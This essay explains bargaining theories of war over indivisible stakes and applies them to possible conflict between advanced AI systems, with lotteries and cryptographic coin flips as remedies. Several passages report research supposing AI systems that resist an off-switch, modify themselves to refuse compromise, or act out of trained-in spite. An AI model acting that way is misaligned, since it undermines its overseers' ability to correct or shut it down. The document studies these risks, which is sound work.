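# Indivisible stakes and winner-take-all resources in conflict between advanced AI systems

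## What makes a stake indivisible, and why might that lead to a fight?

Scholars of war and bargaining use the term "issue indivisibility" for a dispute over something that the parties can allocate in only a few ways, none of which gives every party at least what it expects from fighting. A throne is the textbook case, since only one claimant can sit on it. Political scientists disagree about whether such stakes cause wars. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the idea because AI systems, or the governments and companies behind them, might one day compete for things that look hard to share, such as sole authority, the values that steer the future, or the matter and energy of space.

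### War as a costly lottery

War is destructive, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement ends it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle is why rational leaders fail to find a bargain that both prefer to war. He argues that showing each side expected to gain by fighting is not enough to explain a war, because a bargain might have given them the same gains with less destruction.

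His model treats war as a costly lottery, in which each side has some probability of winning the prize and both lose something by fighting. Suppose two parties, A and B, want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Fighting destroys 20 per cent of the prize, so the winner gets 80. A can then expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32.

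If A and B instead divide the prize by agreement, A does better than war with any share above 48. B does better with any share above 32, which leaves A with less than 68. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 48 and 68 to fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width, 20, equals the value the war would have destroyed. A split of 60 to 40, which follows the odds of victory, leaves A 12 better off than war and B 8 better off. The model shows only that this range exists, not where in it the parties will end up.

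The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), assumes that fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If A wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Fearon instead subtracts a fixed cost from each side's expected winnings. In his example, two players divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any division from $31–$69 to $69–$31. The two versions agree when the parties can split the prize but not when they can't.

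Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, there must be one true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, the parties must not love risk, meaning that each must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the prize must divide smoothly, so that some feasible settlement always falls inside the range that both parties prefer to fighting.

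If the two sides disagree about their chances of winning, they can easily miss the range of deals that both should prefer to fighting. If B wrongly puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, it will hold out for 56, while A still holds out for 48. Together they demand 104, more than the prize is worth. Fearon traces such disagreements to private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them. This cause of war is separate from indivisibility and can operate even when the prize is easy to divide, as money is.

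### What happens when nobody can split the prize

Suppose instead that A and B agree perfectly about the odds but cannot divide the prize.

| Outcome | A receives | B receives | Who would rather fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected value) | 48 | 32 | – |
| Split, 60 to 40 | 60 | 40 | Nobody |
| Split, 70 to 30 | 70 | 30 | B |
| A takes everything | 100 | 0 | B |
| B takes everything | 0 | 100 | A |

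Only the outcomes in the last two rows remain, and in each of them the party that gets nothing would rather fight. Both parties would still accept anything from 48 to 68, but no available outcome is in that range. So there seems to be no bargaining range, although Powell holds that the real problem is that the parties can't commit to a deal.

Even a stake that can be divided may lead to war if it divides only into large pieces. If A and B could cut the prize only into equal halves, they would keep the peace, because 50 lies inside the range. But if war destroyed only 2 per cent of the prize, fighting would be worth 58.8 to A and 39.2 to B. The range would shrink to between 58.8 and 60.8, and A would no longer accept an equal split. The less a war destroys, the more finely the parties need to be able to divide the prize. Fearon makes this point when he writes that small losses from war, combined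 with bad luck, could make it rational to fight over a coarse stake.

War over an all-or-nothing prize requires both sides to expect a positive return from fighting, so the weaker side may yield when power is very unequal. In Powell's version, a side that would otherwise get nothing fights if it has any chance of winning, since even a small chance at a damaged prize is better than none of it. With Fearon's fixed costs, it may not. Suppose the prize is worth 100, A wins with probability 0.9, and war costs each side 20. B can expect 10 − 20 = −10 from fighting, so it gives up the whole prize. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War* give the rule that war results when a stake is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range, but here the range is only 40 wide and B still yields.

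### Five sources of indivisibility

Parties fail to share things for different reasons, and a remedy that addresses one may not address another. A single dispute can involve several of these reasons.

The simplest reason a stake can be indivisible is that it is a single physical object. A divorcing couple may both want the dog, and two AI systems might both want to steer a single probe that has already left the solar system and can fly only one course. But people can often take turns with an object they can't divide, so being a single object rarely makes a stake indivisible by itself. The couple can alternate weeks with the dog. Fearon makes this point with the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian war. In principle, the rival candidates could have taken turns, say three years for one and one year for the other. Presumably nobody proposed this, because alternating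 kings would have broken too many conventions to work within Spain. The probe is harder to share, since each course correction may rule out the other system's destination.

Other things can be divided but work only when whole. Two towns gain nothing from owning half a bridge each. For AI developers, the most likely example is a computing cluster just large enough to train a leading model, since either half could train only a mediocre one. Suppose each half in the running example is worth 30 on its own instead of 50. Dividing the prize would then waste more of its value than war would. B would refuse its half because it expects 32 from war, and A has even more reason to refuse.

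A party's values can also make part of an object worthless to it, even if the object is easy to divide. A vegetarian who wants no meat in a shared kitchen gains little from a rule that keeps it to one shelf. An AI system might likewise want some practice to happen nowhere, and would see ridding only half the universe of that practice as a failure. Fearon mentions abortion as a possible example from domestic politics, but says he is not wholly convinced by it.

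Milder preferences than these can also rule out a peaceful split. Suppose A and B both value a share by its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole. If the whole prize is worth 100, the winner of a war keeps 80 per cent of it and values that share at 64. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so A expects 0.6 × 64 = 38.4 from war, and B expects 25.6. To do as well by agreement, A needs about 62 per cent of the prize and B about 51 per cent. Those shares add up to 113 per cent, so no split satisfies both, even though the prize can be physically divided.

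Fearon's assumption about risk excludes preferences of this kind. He thought it a safe assumption for state leaders, because most want to keep their power and territory, and a leader who loved such gambles would behave like a compulsive gambler and could expect to lose the state eventually. The assumption is less obviously safe for AI systems, whose preferences come from training. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton (2022) warns that training artificial general intelligences (AGIs, AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better) to beat their opponents could favour spite, since harming a rival then earns as much reward as doing better oneself. He also describes an "unforgiving" agent, which would punish its counterpart indefinitely rather than accept any settlement except its favourite. Clifton considers the extreme forms, in which an agent loses nothing it values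 by fighting, quite unlikely, but weaker forms still narrow the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

Sometimes nobody could enforce a division. Two business partners may agree to share a bank account equally, but if either can empty it overnight, neither has a secure half. This is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a settlement to war, but the settlement fails because at least one of them could gain by breaking it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not build trust here as they might between traders, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate.

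Dividing a stake can also lead to a fight if one side's share makes it stronger. Suppose A and B agree to split a prize of 100, with 60 for A and 40 for B, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A's share includes a hill that overlooks B's land, which raises A's chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.9. If the two then bargain again over the whole prize, A can expect 72 from war and will accept no less, so B keeps at most 28. B does better to fight at once for an expected 32, ignoring what it would gain from its share in the meantime. Powell gives the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967 as an example of a stake that changes the balance of power when it changes hands.

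In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) describes stakes that could be hard to divide in a possible conflict between AI systems and people. If the AI systems accept an off-switch, they will be weaker in every later negotiation. Even a limited right to improve themselves would shift some power to them, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. The same reasoning applies to rival AI systems bargaining over who may grow and how fast, although the paper does not discuss that case.

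Finally, a stake may be indivisible only because a party has declared it so. The number of job cuts in a labor dispute can be divided, but a union leader who has promised the members not to accept a single cut has made compromise hard. An AI system might even alter itself so that it can no longer accept a partial share. When a party does this to get a better deal, the result is manufactured indivisibility, which is dangerous if both sides do it. Suppose A binds itself to take no less than 65 and B binds itself to take no less than 45. Either demand alone is within the bargaining range, but together they come to 110, which is more than the whole stake. Clifton counts such incompatible commitments as a central route to catastrophic conflict between AGIs, and points out that a greater ability to make binding commitments does not remove it, since each agent may have to commit before it knows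 what the other has done. A party can also be sincere in declaring a stake indivisible. Powell reports the political scientist Stacie Goddard's view that territory comes to look indivisible through the arguments the parties use to justify their claims while they bargain.

In several of these cases, economists would first suggest a side payment, which compensates the party that gives up the disputed good with some other good. In the running example, A could take the whole prize and pay B 40 out of its other wealth, which would leave both as well off as a 60 to 40 split. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a short teaching page, concludes that because side payments are possible, indivisibility explains war in theory but not in practice.

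### Why the question arises for AI systems

The 1996 paper *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* studies a small version of this problem among software agents. It uses the term "true conflicts" for encounters in which no deal would leave both agents better off than they would be without one. Later work takes its vocabulary from Fearon. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions issue indivisibility in a footnote as a third cause of conflict, and the review questions in AI Safety Book's *Conflict* include it among the factors that could lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating. Clifton lists "indivisibility and inability to randomize" as a separate way that rational agents can end up with an outcome they all regret.

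*A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including diplomacy between national AGI projects and negotiations over the rules for settling space. The costly-lottery model suits such disputes only while the parties are roughly comparable in strength. Goldstein, who applies it to AI systems with about human-level power, observes that strategic models stop being interesting when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because that side loses almost nothing by fighting. In the running example, if A wins with probability 0.99 and war destroys 1 per cent of the prize, the bargaining range gives A between about 98 and 99 per cent of the prize, leaving B at most about 2 per cent.

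Three stakes seem most likely to be indivisible between rivals of comparable strength. Sole authority is hard to share, as the throne is, especially if the world is heading for a singleton, an order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Permanent values raise a different difficulty. After lock-in, nobody can easily change the values that steer the future, so a party that loses the argument before then may never get to reopen it. The resources of space seem the easiest of the three to divide because there is so much of them, unless some party's values make a share worthless or no border would hold.

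Most writers on AI and war nevertheless treat indivisibility as a minor issue. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the race between states to build superintelligence, dismisses it in a footnote, citing Fearon's argument that real conflicts usually involve many issues and so leave room for compromise. That is a good reason to doubt that a quarrel over one island or one crown must end in war, since the parties nearly always have something else to trade, but it is weaker when the stake is control of everything that comes afterwards. Any compensation for the loser would then have to come out of the prize, and the loser would have to trust a winner whom nobody could force to hand it over.

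## Does indivisibility cause war, or does it hide a failure to commit?

Fearon calls indivisible stakes a "logically tenable" explanation for war, but he doubts that they often cause one and finds private information and the inability to commit more compelling explanations. States can trade one issue against another or pay each other in money or goods. Where a dispute really has only two possible outcomes, the parties could take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, he notes, apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among their families and so avoided internal wars.

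Rulers have often put a price on land. Before the age of nationalism, princes bought, sold and partitioned territory, and in the nineteenth century the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Fearon adds that in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The Cuban case is weaker support, because the United States and Spain went to war that same year.

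Fearon accepts that leaders often act as though they cannot divide a stake, but he thinks the reason usually lies in domestic politics. The provinces of Europe were no harder to divide in 1919 than in 1815, yet rulers at the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the continent's borders after the Napoleonic wars, could trade them more easily than the leaders who negotiated after the First World War. This was partly because nationalism had since made giving up a province more politically damaging at home.

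### Powell's proof

Powell makes the stronger claim that a bargaining range exists even when nobody can divide the stake. He wanted to explain wars between parties who know each other well. Private information may explain how a civil war starts, but it explains a long one poorly, because after a few years each side has usually learned what the other can do. It also explains the war in 1939 poorly. On Powell's reading, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. An indivisible stake seems to explain such wars, since even perfectly informed parties might find no settlement they could both accept.

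Powell's argument against this explanation treats war as a way of allocating the prize. In the running example, war gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and B a 40 per cent chance, and is worth 48 to A and 32 to B. Suppose the parties instead agree to award the prize by lottery at the same odds. The prize stays whole, so A can expect 60 and B can expect 40, which is more than either can expect from fighting. In Powell's symbols, the lottery is worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B, while war reduces both figures by the fraction *d*. Both sides prefer the lottery as long as each has some chance of winning and war destroys some of the prize's value.

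The odds of the draw need not match the odds of war. A prefers the draw to war if it gives A more than a 48 per cent chance of winning, and B prefers it if it gives A less than a 68 per cent chance. This is the same bargaining range as for a divisible prize, because the parties can divide the chance of winning instead of the prize.

The proof also works for contests more complicated than a single war, such as a crisis with several rounds of threats and offers before any fighting. Powell needs only the chance that each side prevails and the average share of the prize destroyed in each case. Suppose the prize is worth 100. A prevails 60 per cent of the time, with a tenth of the prize destroyed, and B prevails 40 per cent of the time, after a long struggle that destroys two-fifths. A can expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 from the contest, and B can expect 0.4 × 60 = 24. A random draw for the intact prize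 with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both prefer it to the contest. B gains more from the draw because its victories destroy more of the prize.

Powell assumes complete information, so the parties agree on these numbers. If they disagree about their strength, they may find no draw that both accept, just as they may find no acceptable split of a divisible prize.

Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration. Two parties to a contract dispute can both save the cost of a lawsuit by going to an arbitrator, if each has about the same chance of winning there as in court. Arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling or sue anyway. States disputing an indivisible stake are like litigants whose arbitrator cannot enforce a ruling. They can find an agreement that both prefer to war, but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Powell therefore counts only two rationalist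 explanations of war, informational problems and commitment problems.

Powell extends the argument to parties that like to gamble, whom Fearon's model had excluded. In the earlier case, where A and B value a share of the prize by its square, war was worth 38.4 to A and 25.6 to B, and no split could satisfy both. A random draw for the whole prize is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. It offers the same gamble as war without the destruction, so a love of risk gives neither side a reason to refuse it. Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out. Powell reasons similarly about the advantage of striking first. Both sides would prefer some agreement to war, but each may be tempted to attack after making it.

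The proof assumes that each party cares only about who ends up with the prize and how much of it survives. A party that enjoys fighting might prefer war, an exception Fearon also makes. So might people who could bear to lose a shrine in battle but would think it shameful to stake it on a random draw with the same odds.

### Homelands and holy places

Scholars who give indivisibility a larger role have often studied land that people regard as part of their identity. Toft (2001) argues in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* that ethnic war becomes likely when a minority demands independence for the territory it occupies and the state considers that territory indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can reach a deal. Toft treats a homeland as an attribute of the group that its members can't trade like property. Physically dividing a thing can sometimes destroy everything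 people valued in it, as in the biblical story Toft recalls, in which Solomon proposed to cut a disputed child in half.

In Toft's account, a state with several ethnic minorities may also refuse to give up a region because it fears that independence for one minority will encourage the others to demand it too. Suppose a state has four restless regions, each worth 10, and expects that losing one would lead to losing the other three. Giving up one region would then mean a loss of 40. This could explain why governments fight over land that seems worthless. But it also fits Fearon's view that the cause usually lies outside the disputed thing, because the obstacle is the state's relations with its other minorities.

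Toft tests part of the theory on 207 ethnic groups, scoring each from 0 for no rebellion to 7 for protracted civil war. Groups that formed a majority in one region averaged 2.78. The average was about 1.2 for groups concentrated in a region where they were a minority, 0.7 for groups scattered across a country and 0.3 for groups living mainly in cities. In a second analysis that controlled for settlement patterns and other factors, groups living in what they saw as their homeland scored 0.88 higher than other groups.

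These results support the claim about homelands better than the claim about precedent. Groups in states with at least three concentrated minorities were not significantly more rebellious than others. Toft points out that such states made up 91 per cent of the cases, which left little to compare them with. Groups in resource-rich regions were somewhat less violent, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Toft takes the difference as a sign that states can bargain over resources more easily than over sovereignty.

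Regional majorities are also better able to fight, as Toft's theory says, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the violence comes from seeing land as indivisible. But strength alone wouldn't explain the violence, because in the costly-lottery model a stronger group should get better terms without a war. Something else has to prevent a deal. It could be attachment to the land or the group's fear that the government will take back any autonomy it grants.

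Toft also compares two regions that sought more independence from Russia in the early 1990s. Moscow worried about setting a precedent in both cases. Tatarstan accepted greater autonomy and signed a treaty in February 1994. Chechnya held out for full independence, and Russian troops moved in that December. Toft attributes the difference to where people lived, because Tatars were spread across Russia while Chechens were concentrated in their own region. The Tatar settlement shows that parties can sometimes divide sovereignty into smaller powers and bargain over those, at least when the weaker side will accept less than full independence.

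She argues that even if side payments can always make a stake divisible, we still have to ask why some people accept them and others do not. Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all refused such offers. They might have accepted better terms or more credible promises, but the possibility of a payment does not explain why a war happened without one.

Ron Hassner, a political scientist who studies conflicts over holy places, gives three conditions that make a place indivisible. Believers must think that dividing it would destroy much of its value, which rules out a split. Its boundaries must be fixed, which rules out moving the border to suit both sides. And it must have no substitute, which rules out compensation. None of these conditions rules out a lottery, so Powell's proof still applies unless believers object to the lottery itself. Powell also reports Hassner's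 view that disputed territory comes to look less divisible the longer a dispute lasts. If so, delay can turn a dispute that a split would have settled into one that needs a lottery.

### The record of territorial claims

If people can't divide land they hold dear, disputes over it should turn violent more often and end in agreement less often. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* describes such expectations but takes a more optimistic view of sacred-land conflicts, based on evolutionary and cognitive research into religion. Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, tested similar predictions on 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. They asked whether the land had intangible value, such as being a homeland, a historical possession or a sacred site.

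As predicted, states were significantly more likely to have militarised disputes and wars over land with high intangible value. But they were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over it, which surprised Hensel and Mitchell. A stake that rivals often settle by agreement can't be indivisible in the strict sense, however strongly they feel about it.

One explanation is that governments try harder to settle claims that matter to them, by whatever means they have. *Bones of contention* (2008) extends the comparison to disputes over maritime zones and cross-border rivers. It treats force and peaceful methods as alternative tools of policy, and finds that states become more likely to use both in some circumstances. On this reading, the intangible value of land is evidence of how much a government cares about it, but little evidence of whether anyone can divide it.

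The pattern could also fit Powell's theory if the parties reached agreements and then went to war because one of them broke the terms. The two correlations cannot settle this, because they do not show whether the agreements came before or after the fighting. The sample also leaves out the Middle East and South Asia, and with them Jerusalem and Kashmir, two of the cases that writers on indivisible territory cite most often.

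### Why a draw is harder to keep than a split

Powell grants that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, and calls this an interesting problem. But he argues that it does not explain war, because an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting still exists. His argument leaves open how hard that agreement is to keep, and a random draw is at a clear disadvantage there.

If A and B split a divisible prize 60 to 40, each gets more than it could expect from fighting, so neither has a reason to break the deal as long as the odds of winning a war stay the same. If they instead draw lots for an indivisible prize, one of them gets nothing. The loser could then expect to gain 48 by fighting if it is A, or 32 if it is B, so it will fight unless something holds it to its promise to accept the result. Unlike the split, the lottery therefore prevents war only if the penalty for breaking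 that promise is at least as large as the loser's expected gain from fighting.

Powell himself warns that the label "commitment problem" is of little use if the inability to commit causes war differently in each case. He finds a common mechanism in large, rapid shifts of power. A party that is about to grow stronger can't credibly promise to leave its rival's current share alone, so the rival fights while it still has the advantage. Powell uses this mechanism to explain preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes in which a concession strengthens the other side. He adds a separate argument about the cost of guarding a peace.

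In Powell's model of preventive war, the prize yields benefits year after year and one side's chance of victory is about to rise by Δ. If both sides value the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize (*d* = 0.2), A's chance would have to rise by more than 25 percentage points, from 0.6 to above 0.85, before B attacked. But the loser of a random draw for an indivisible prize has a reason to attack even if the odds stay at 0.6. An indivisible stake therefore creates a commitment problem that does not depend on a shift in power.

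The table below shows how the two obstacles combine when both sides know their chances of winning a war and those chances don't change. It uses Powell's assumption that war destroys only a fraction of the prize, so a party left with nothing always gains by fighting.

| | The parties can bind themselves | The parties cannot bind themselves |
|---|---|---|
| They can split the prize | Peace, by a split or a draw | Peace, by a split |
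| They cannot split the prize | Peace, by a draw | War |

War occurs only when the parties can neither split the prize nor commit to an agreement. Changing either condition would prevent it, so it makes little sense to call only one of them the real cause. Powell is right that indivisibility alone can't produce a war between informed, rational parties. But among parties that can't commit, indivisibility determines whether they fight.

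Even when both sides would gain from a draw, the gain may be too small to outweigh their distrust. Nationalism and religious belief can lead people to value a place over a very long time, so the losses from a single war seem small. Suppose a war destroys two years' worth of a territory's benefits. A party that looks ten years ahead sees a loss of 20 per cent, but one that looks a hundred years ahead sees a loss of 2 per cent. If A takes the longer view, war is worth 58.8 to it and a fair draw is worth 60. If A also thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that it would get nothing after winning the draw, the draw's value falls to 58.2 and A prefers to fight. If A looked only ten years ahead, it would accept the draw as long as it put that chance below 20 per cent.

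Fearon mentions payments, linkage, alternation and lotteries together as ways to create settlements between the extremes. But a single lottery depends more on trust than payment in instalments or alternation does. A side that is being paid in instalments has a reason not to attack, because the other side can stop paying if it does. A claimant whose turn on the throne comes next year also has something to lose by fighting now. The loser of a single draw has no such reason to keep the agreement, because no later payment or turn is at risk.

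## Could a lottery replace a fight?

Clifton, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two countries fighting over a holy site that neither will divide. They could agree on odds and draw lots for the site, but the loser would then have no reason to concede unless something already committed it to honour the result.

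A draw therefore requires that the parties be able to produce a random result and bind themselves to it. Clifton cites work by Kalai and colleagues (2010) showing that informed agents with both abilities can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. AI systems should find it easy to produce the random result, because cryptographers have had methods for doing so since 1981, but binding the loser is much harder.

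### What would stop the loser from fighting?

If B loses the 60 to 40 draw in the running example, it has nothing, so it has a reason to fight: a 40 per cent chance at the 80 that would survive a war is still worth 32. Better odds in the draw would not have removed that reason, because the loser has nothing whatever the odds were.

Let *q* be B's chance of winning a war once A holds the prize, and let *K* be the penalty B would suffer for breaking the agreement, such as lost trade or punishment by others. B expects 80*q* − *K* from fighting and 0 from accepting the result, so it stays peaceful if *K* is at least 80*q*. If holding the prize gives A no military advantage, *q* is still 0.4 and the penalty must be at least 32. If it makes A so much stronger that B's chance falls to 0.1, a penalty of 8 is enough. Without any penalty, B's chance would have to fall to zero. If B instead loses a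 fixed 20 from war however it ends, as in Fearon's model, it gains nothing by fighting once its chance falls to 0.2, even without a penalty.

The agreement must also bind A, which could expect 48 from fighting if it lost the draw. If the agreement binds only B, A keeps the prize when it wins the draw and goes to war when it loses. The draw is then worth 60 + 0.4 × 48 = 79.2 to A and 0.4 × 32 = 12.8 to B, so B would do better to refuse it and fight immediately for an expected 32. The stronger side needs to face the larger penalty because it expects more from fighting, but it is usually harder to punish.

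If the parties rely on the prize to strengthen its new owner, the handover has to be fast. B is most tempted to attack between the draw and the handover, when its chance of victory is still 0.4 but B knows that chance is about to fall. A neutral party could hold the prize beforehand and pass it to the winner at once, but both sides would have to trust that party to follow the draw.

Even a well-meaning umpire might not abide by a lottery's result. The economist Uzi Segal (2015) says that flipping a coin seems the most natural way to award an indivisible good, but warns that it may lead to dynamic inconsistency, where a plan that looked best beforehand no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. An umpire who thought a coin flip fairer than simply giving the prize to A might still think so after the coin has chosen A, and want to flip again. In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal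 reports a similar objection from the economist John Harsanyi, that whoever flips the coin does not have to follow it.

### One draw or many?

A loser has more reason to keep the peace if it expects another draw. *Taming Chance*, by the political theorist Jon Elster (1987), describes how Florence used repeated draws to fill its government in the fourteenth century. Every three years the city's districts and other bodies nominated several thousand citizens, and a committee of 144 voted on them in secret. The names of those it approved went into bags, from which the city drew a new government every two months. Nobody announced who had passed, so even a rejected citizen could believe his turn might come. Elster thinks this belief probably kept many people from making trouble.

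To work out the same incentive for A and B, suppose they draw lots for control of an office at odds of 60 to 40, and draw again whenever a term ends, indefinitely. Permanent control is worth 100, and each party values every year of it at 95 per cent of the year before. The loser of a draw can either wait for the next one or fight for permanent control in a war that destroys a fifth of the office's remaining value.

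| Length of term | Value of waiting, if A has lost | Value of waiting, if B has lost | Does the loser wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 57.0 | 38.0 | Yes |
| 4 years | 48.9 | 32.6 | Yes |
| 5 years | 46.4 | 31.0 | No |
| 10 years | 35.9 | 23.9 | No |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | No |
| *Value of fighting* | *48* | *32* | |

The loser of a draw will accept the result only if the draw decides no more of the future than a war would destroy, which here is a fifth. A five-year term is worth slightly more than that, so the loser fights. If war destroyed only 2 per cent, even one-year terms would be too long.

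The draws must also have no known end. If A and B knew which draw was the last, its loser would fight, just as it would after a single draw. The loser of the second-to-last draw would then expect a war anyway, and would do better to fight at once, while more of the future was still at stake. The same reasoning applies to every earlier draw, so the loser of the first would fight.

A winner might also use its term to prevent the next draw. If holding office raised A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.9, A could expect 72 from fighting and would no longer accept a 60 per cent chance at each new term. So a prize that strengthens its holder makes an agreement to hold one draw easier to keep, but an agreement to hold repeated draws harder. In Florence, the oligarchy later gained separate bags of names, chosen by and from its own members, which supplied nearly half the government. With that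 change the system lasted another century.

Small draws could also distribute separate things, such as a hundred moons worth 1 each. If each moon went to A with probability 0.6, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that A got at least 48 and B at least 32, so that neither would gain by fighting. With ten moons worth 10 each, the chance would be only about 45 per cent. But parties with a hundred moons hardly need a lottery, because they could give 60 to A and 40 to B. A series of draws is more useful for a single thing that can change hands repeatedly, such as an office, but it does not help if the first winner keeps the prize for ever.

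### How can enemies flip a coin?

A and B also need a draw that neither can rig. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), the computer scientist Manuel Blum imagines a divorced couple in different cities who must decide by telephone who gets the car. Neither wants the other to toss a coin out of sight.

Blum's simplest method uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Different numbers must always give different results, and the result must give no clue as to whether the original number was odd or even. The flip then has three steps:

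1. A secretly picks a number, applies the function to it and sends B the result.
2. B guesses whether the number is odd or even.
3. A reveals the number, and B applies the function to check that it gives the same result.

B wins by guessing correctly but can't tell from the result which guess is right. A can't switch to another number after hearing the guess, because no other number would pass the check. A party that chooses at random therefore has an even chance of winning, whatever the other does, as long as both finish the procedure.

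Blum worried that a function this secure might not exist, so his full protocol relies on large numbers being hard to factor. B secretly chooses two prime numbers, say 7 and 11, and announces their product, 77. A picks a number, say 10, squares it to get 100, and sends B the remainder after division by 77, which is 23. The only other numbers below 77 that give this remainder are 32, 45 and 67. A standard calculation puts 10 and 67 in one group and 32 and 45 in the other. B guesses which group A's number came from, and A then reveals the 10.

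To cheat, A would have to reveal 32 or 45 instead. But anyone who knows a number from each group can find the secret primes. The difference between 45 and 10, for example, is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. So A can't cheat unless it can factor B's number. 77 is easy to factor, but Blum used primes of 80 digits, which he assumed nobody could recover within five years using the computers of the time.

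The parties can combine fair coin flips to get other odds. Four flips have sixteen equally likely results. If A wins on six of them, B wins on four, and the other six trigger a restart, A wins 60 per cent of the time.

But A learns the result first and can stop answering if it has lost. Blum's solution is a judge, which could be a computer program. The parties sign their messages so that the judge can tell who cheated and force them to finish. Without a judge, B might insist on starting again whenever A broke off. If A could break off once after losing and flip again, its chance of winning an even flip would rise from one half to three quarters.

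Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no two-party protocol can completely remove the advantage of quitting early if the party left behind must still produce a result. Before the parties exchange messages, the results they would each produce alone are independent, but by the end they must match. Some message must therefore make the results more likely to match, and a party can decide whether to quit at that point according to which result it wants. If the results always match when both parties follow the protocol, some way of quitting shifts the probability of a result by at least 1/(8*r* + 2) in a protocol with *r* rounds. With 101 rounds, this is about an eighth of a percentage point.

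More rounds can keep the advantage of quitting small. In a scheme that Cleve describes, the parties flip many coins and the majority decides. If one party quits, the other fills in the missing flips at random. Quitting therefore replaces just one unwelcome flip with a random one, which matters only when the other flips are split evenly. With 101 flips, quitting can shift the odds by no more than about 4 percentage points. A and B could tolerate that, because each would accept any draw that gave A between a 48 and a 68 per cent chance.

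The two systems could also agree that whoever quits forfeits the prize. Since each wants to win, neither would then gain by quitting. But they might disagree about who had quit, because a lost connection can look just like a deliberate exit to avoid losing. The forfeit would also need enforcing, as the result of the draw does. Neutral participants would help reduce bias in the draw. Cleve notes that existing protocols make the bias negligible when fewer than half of the participants are dishonest.

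The parties could avoid much of this by using a public event that neither can control or call off. Elster calls such draws natural lotteries. In an example he takes from the seventeenth-century writer Thomas Gataker, two travellers who disagree about the road follow the next bird that flies across it. One party may still find a way to rig the draw. Darius of Persia and his rivals agreed that the empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place, and Darius had his horse brought there beforehand with a mare.

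Elster suggests two precautions. The parties can use an event that has already happened, so that nobody can influence it, and if one party picks the event, the other can decide which outcome favours whom. Two AI systems might use the flicker of a distant star whose light left it before either system existed. One would name the star, and the other would say which system each reading favoured. The method would still be unfair if one of them had already secretly recorded that light.

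### Why do states so rarely draw lots?

People have often filled offices and distributed land by lot. Elster reports that Athens chose its council and nearly all its officials this way, but elected its generals and a few magistrates whose work needed special qualifications. In the Old Testament, the tribes of Israel divided their land by lot. Georgia's 1832 land lottery is a precedent for unequal odds, because it gave most citizens one chance but gave orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and some others two.

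Courts have been warier of lotteries. An English ruling of 1665 let juries that could not agree cast lots instead of facing a retrial, but another ruling set it aside eleven years later. By the eighteenth century it was a serious offence for a jury to decide a case by lot. Elster argues for tossing a coin in custody disputes when neither parent is clearly unfit. A long court battle may hurt the child more than a careful decision helps, much as a war destroys part of what both sides want.

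In most of these cases, the people who drew lots were subject to a higher authority. A Georgian who drew a poor plot could not fight the state for a better one. Georgia used the lottery to divide Cherokee land among its own citizens, not to settle the larger conflict over whether they or the Cherokee should have it.

States usually have no higher authority to enforce the result of a draw, which helps to explain why they almost never draw lots for territory. But this can't be the whole explanation, because states sometimes take border disputes to arbitration, even though an arbitrator may also be unable to enforce a ruling. One difference is that an arbitrator gives reasons. A government that loses a province in arbitration can tell its citizens that it had the weaker legal claim, whereas after a draw it can only say that it was unlucky. This fits Fearon's view that domestic politics is often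 the obstacle to such settlements.

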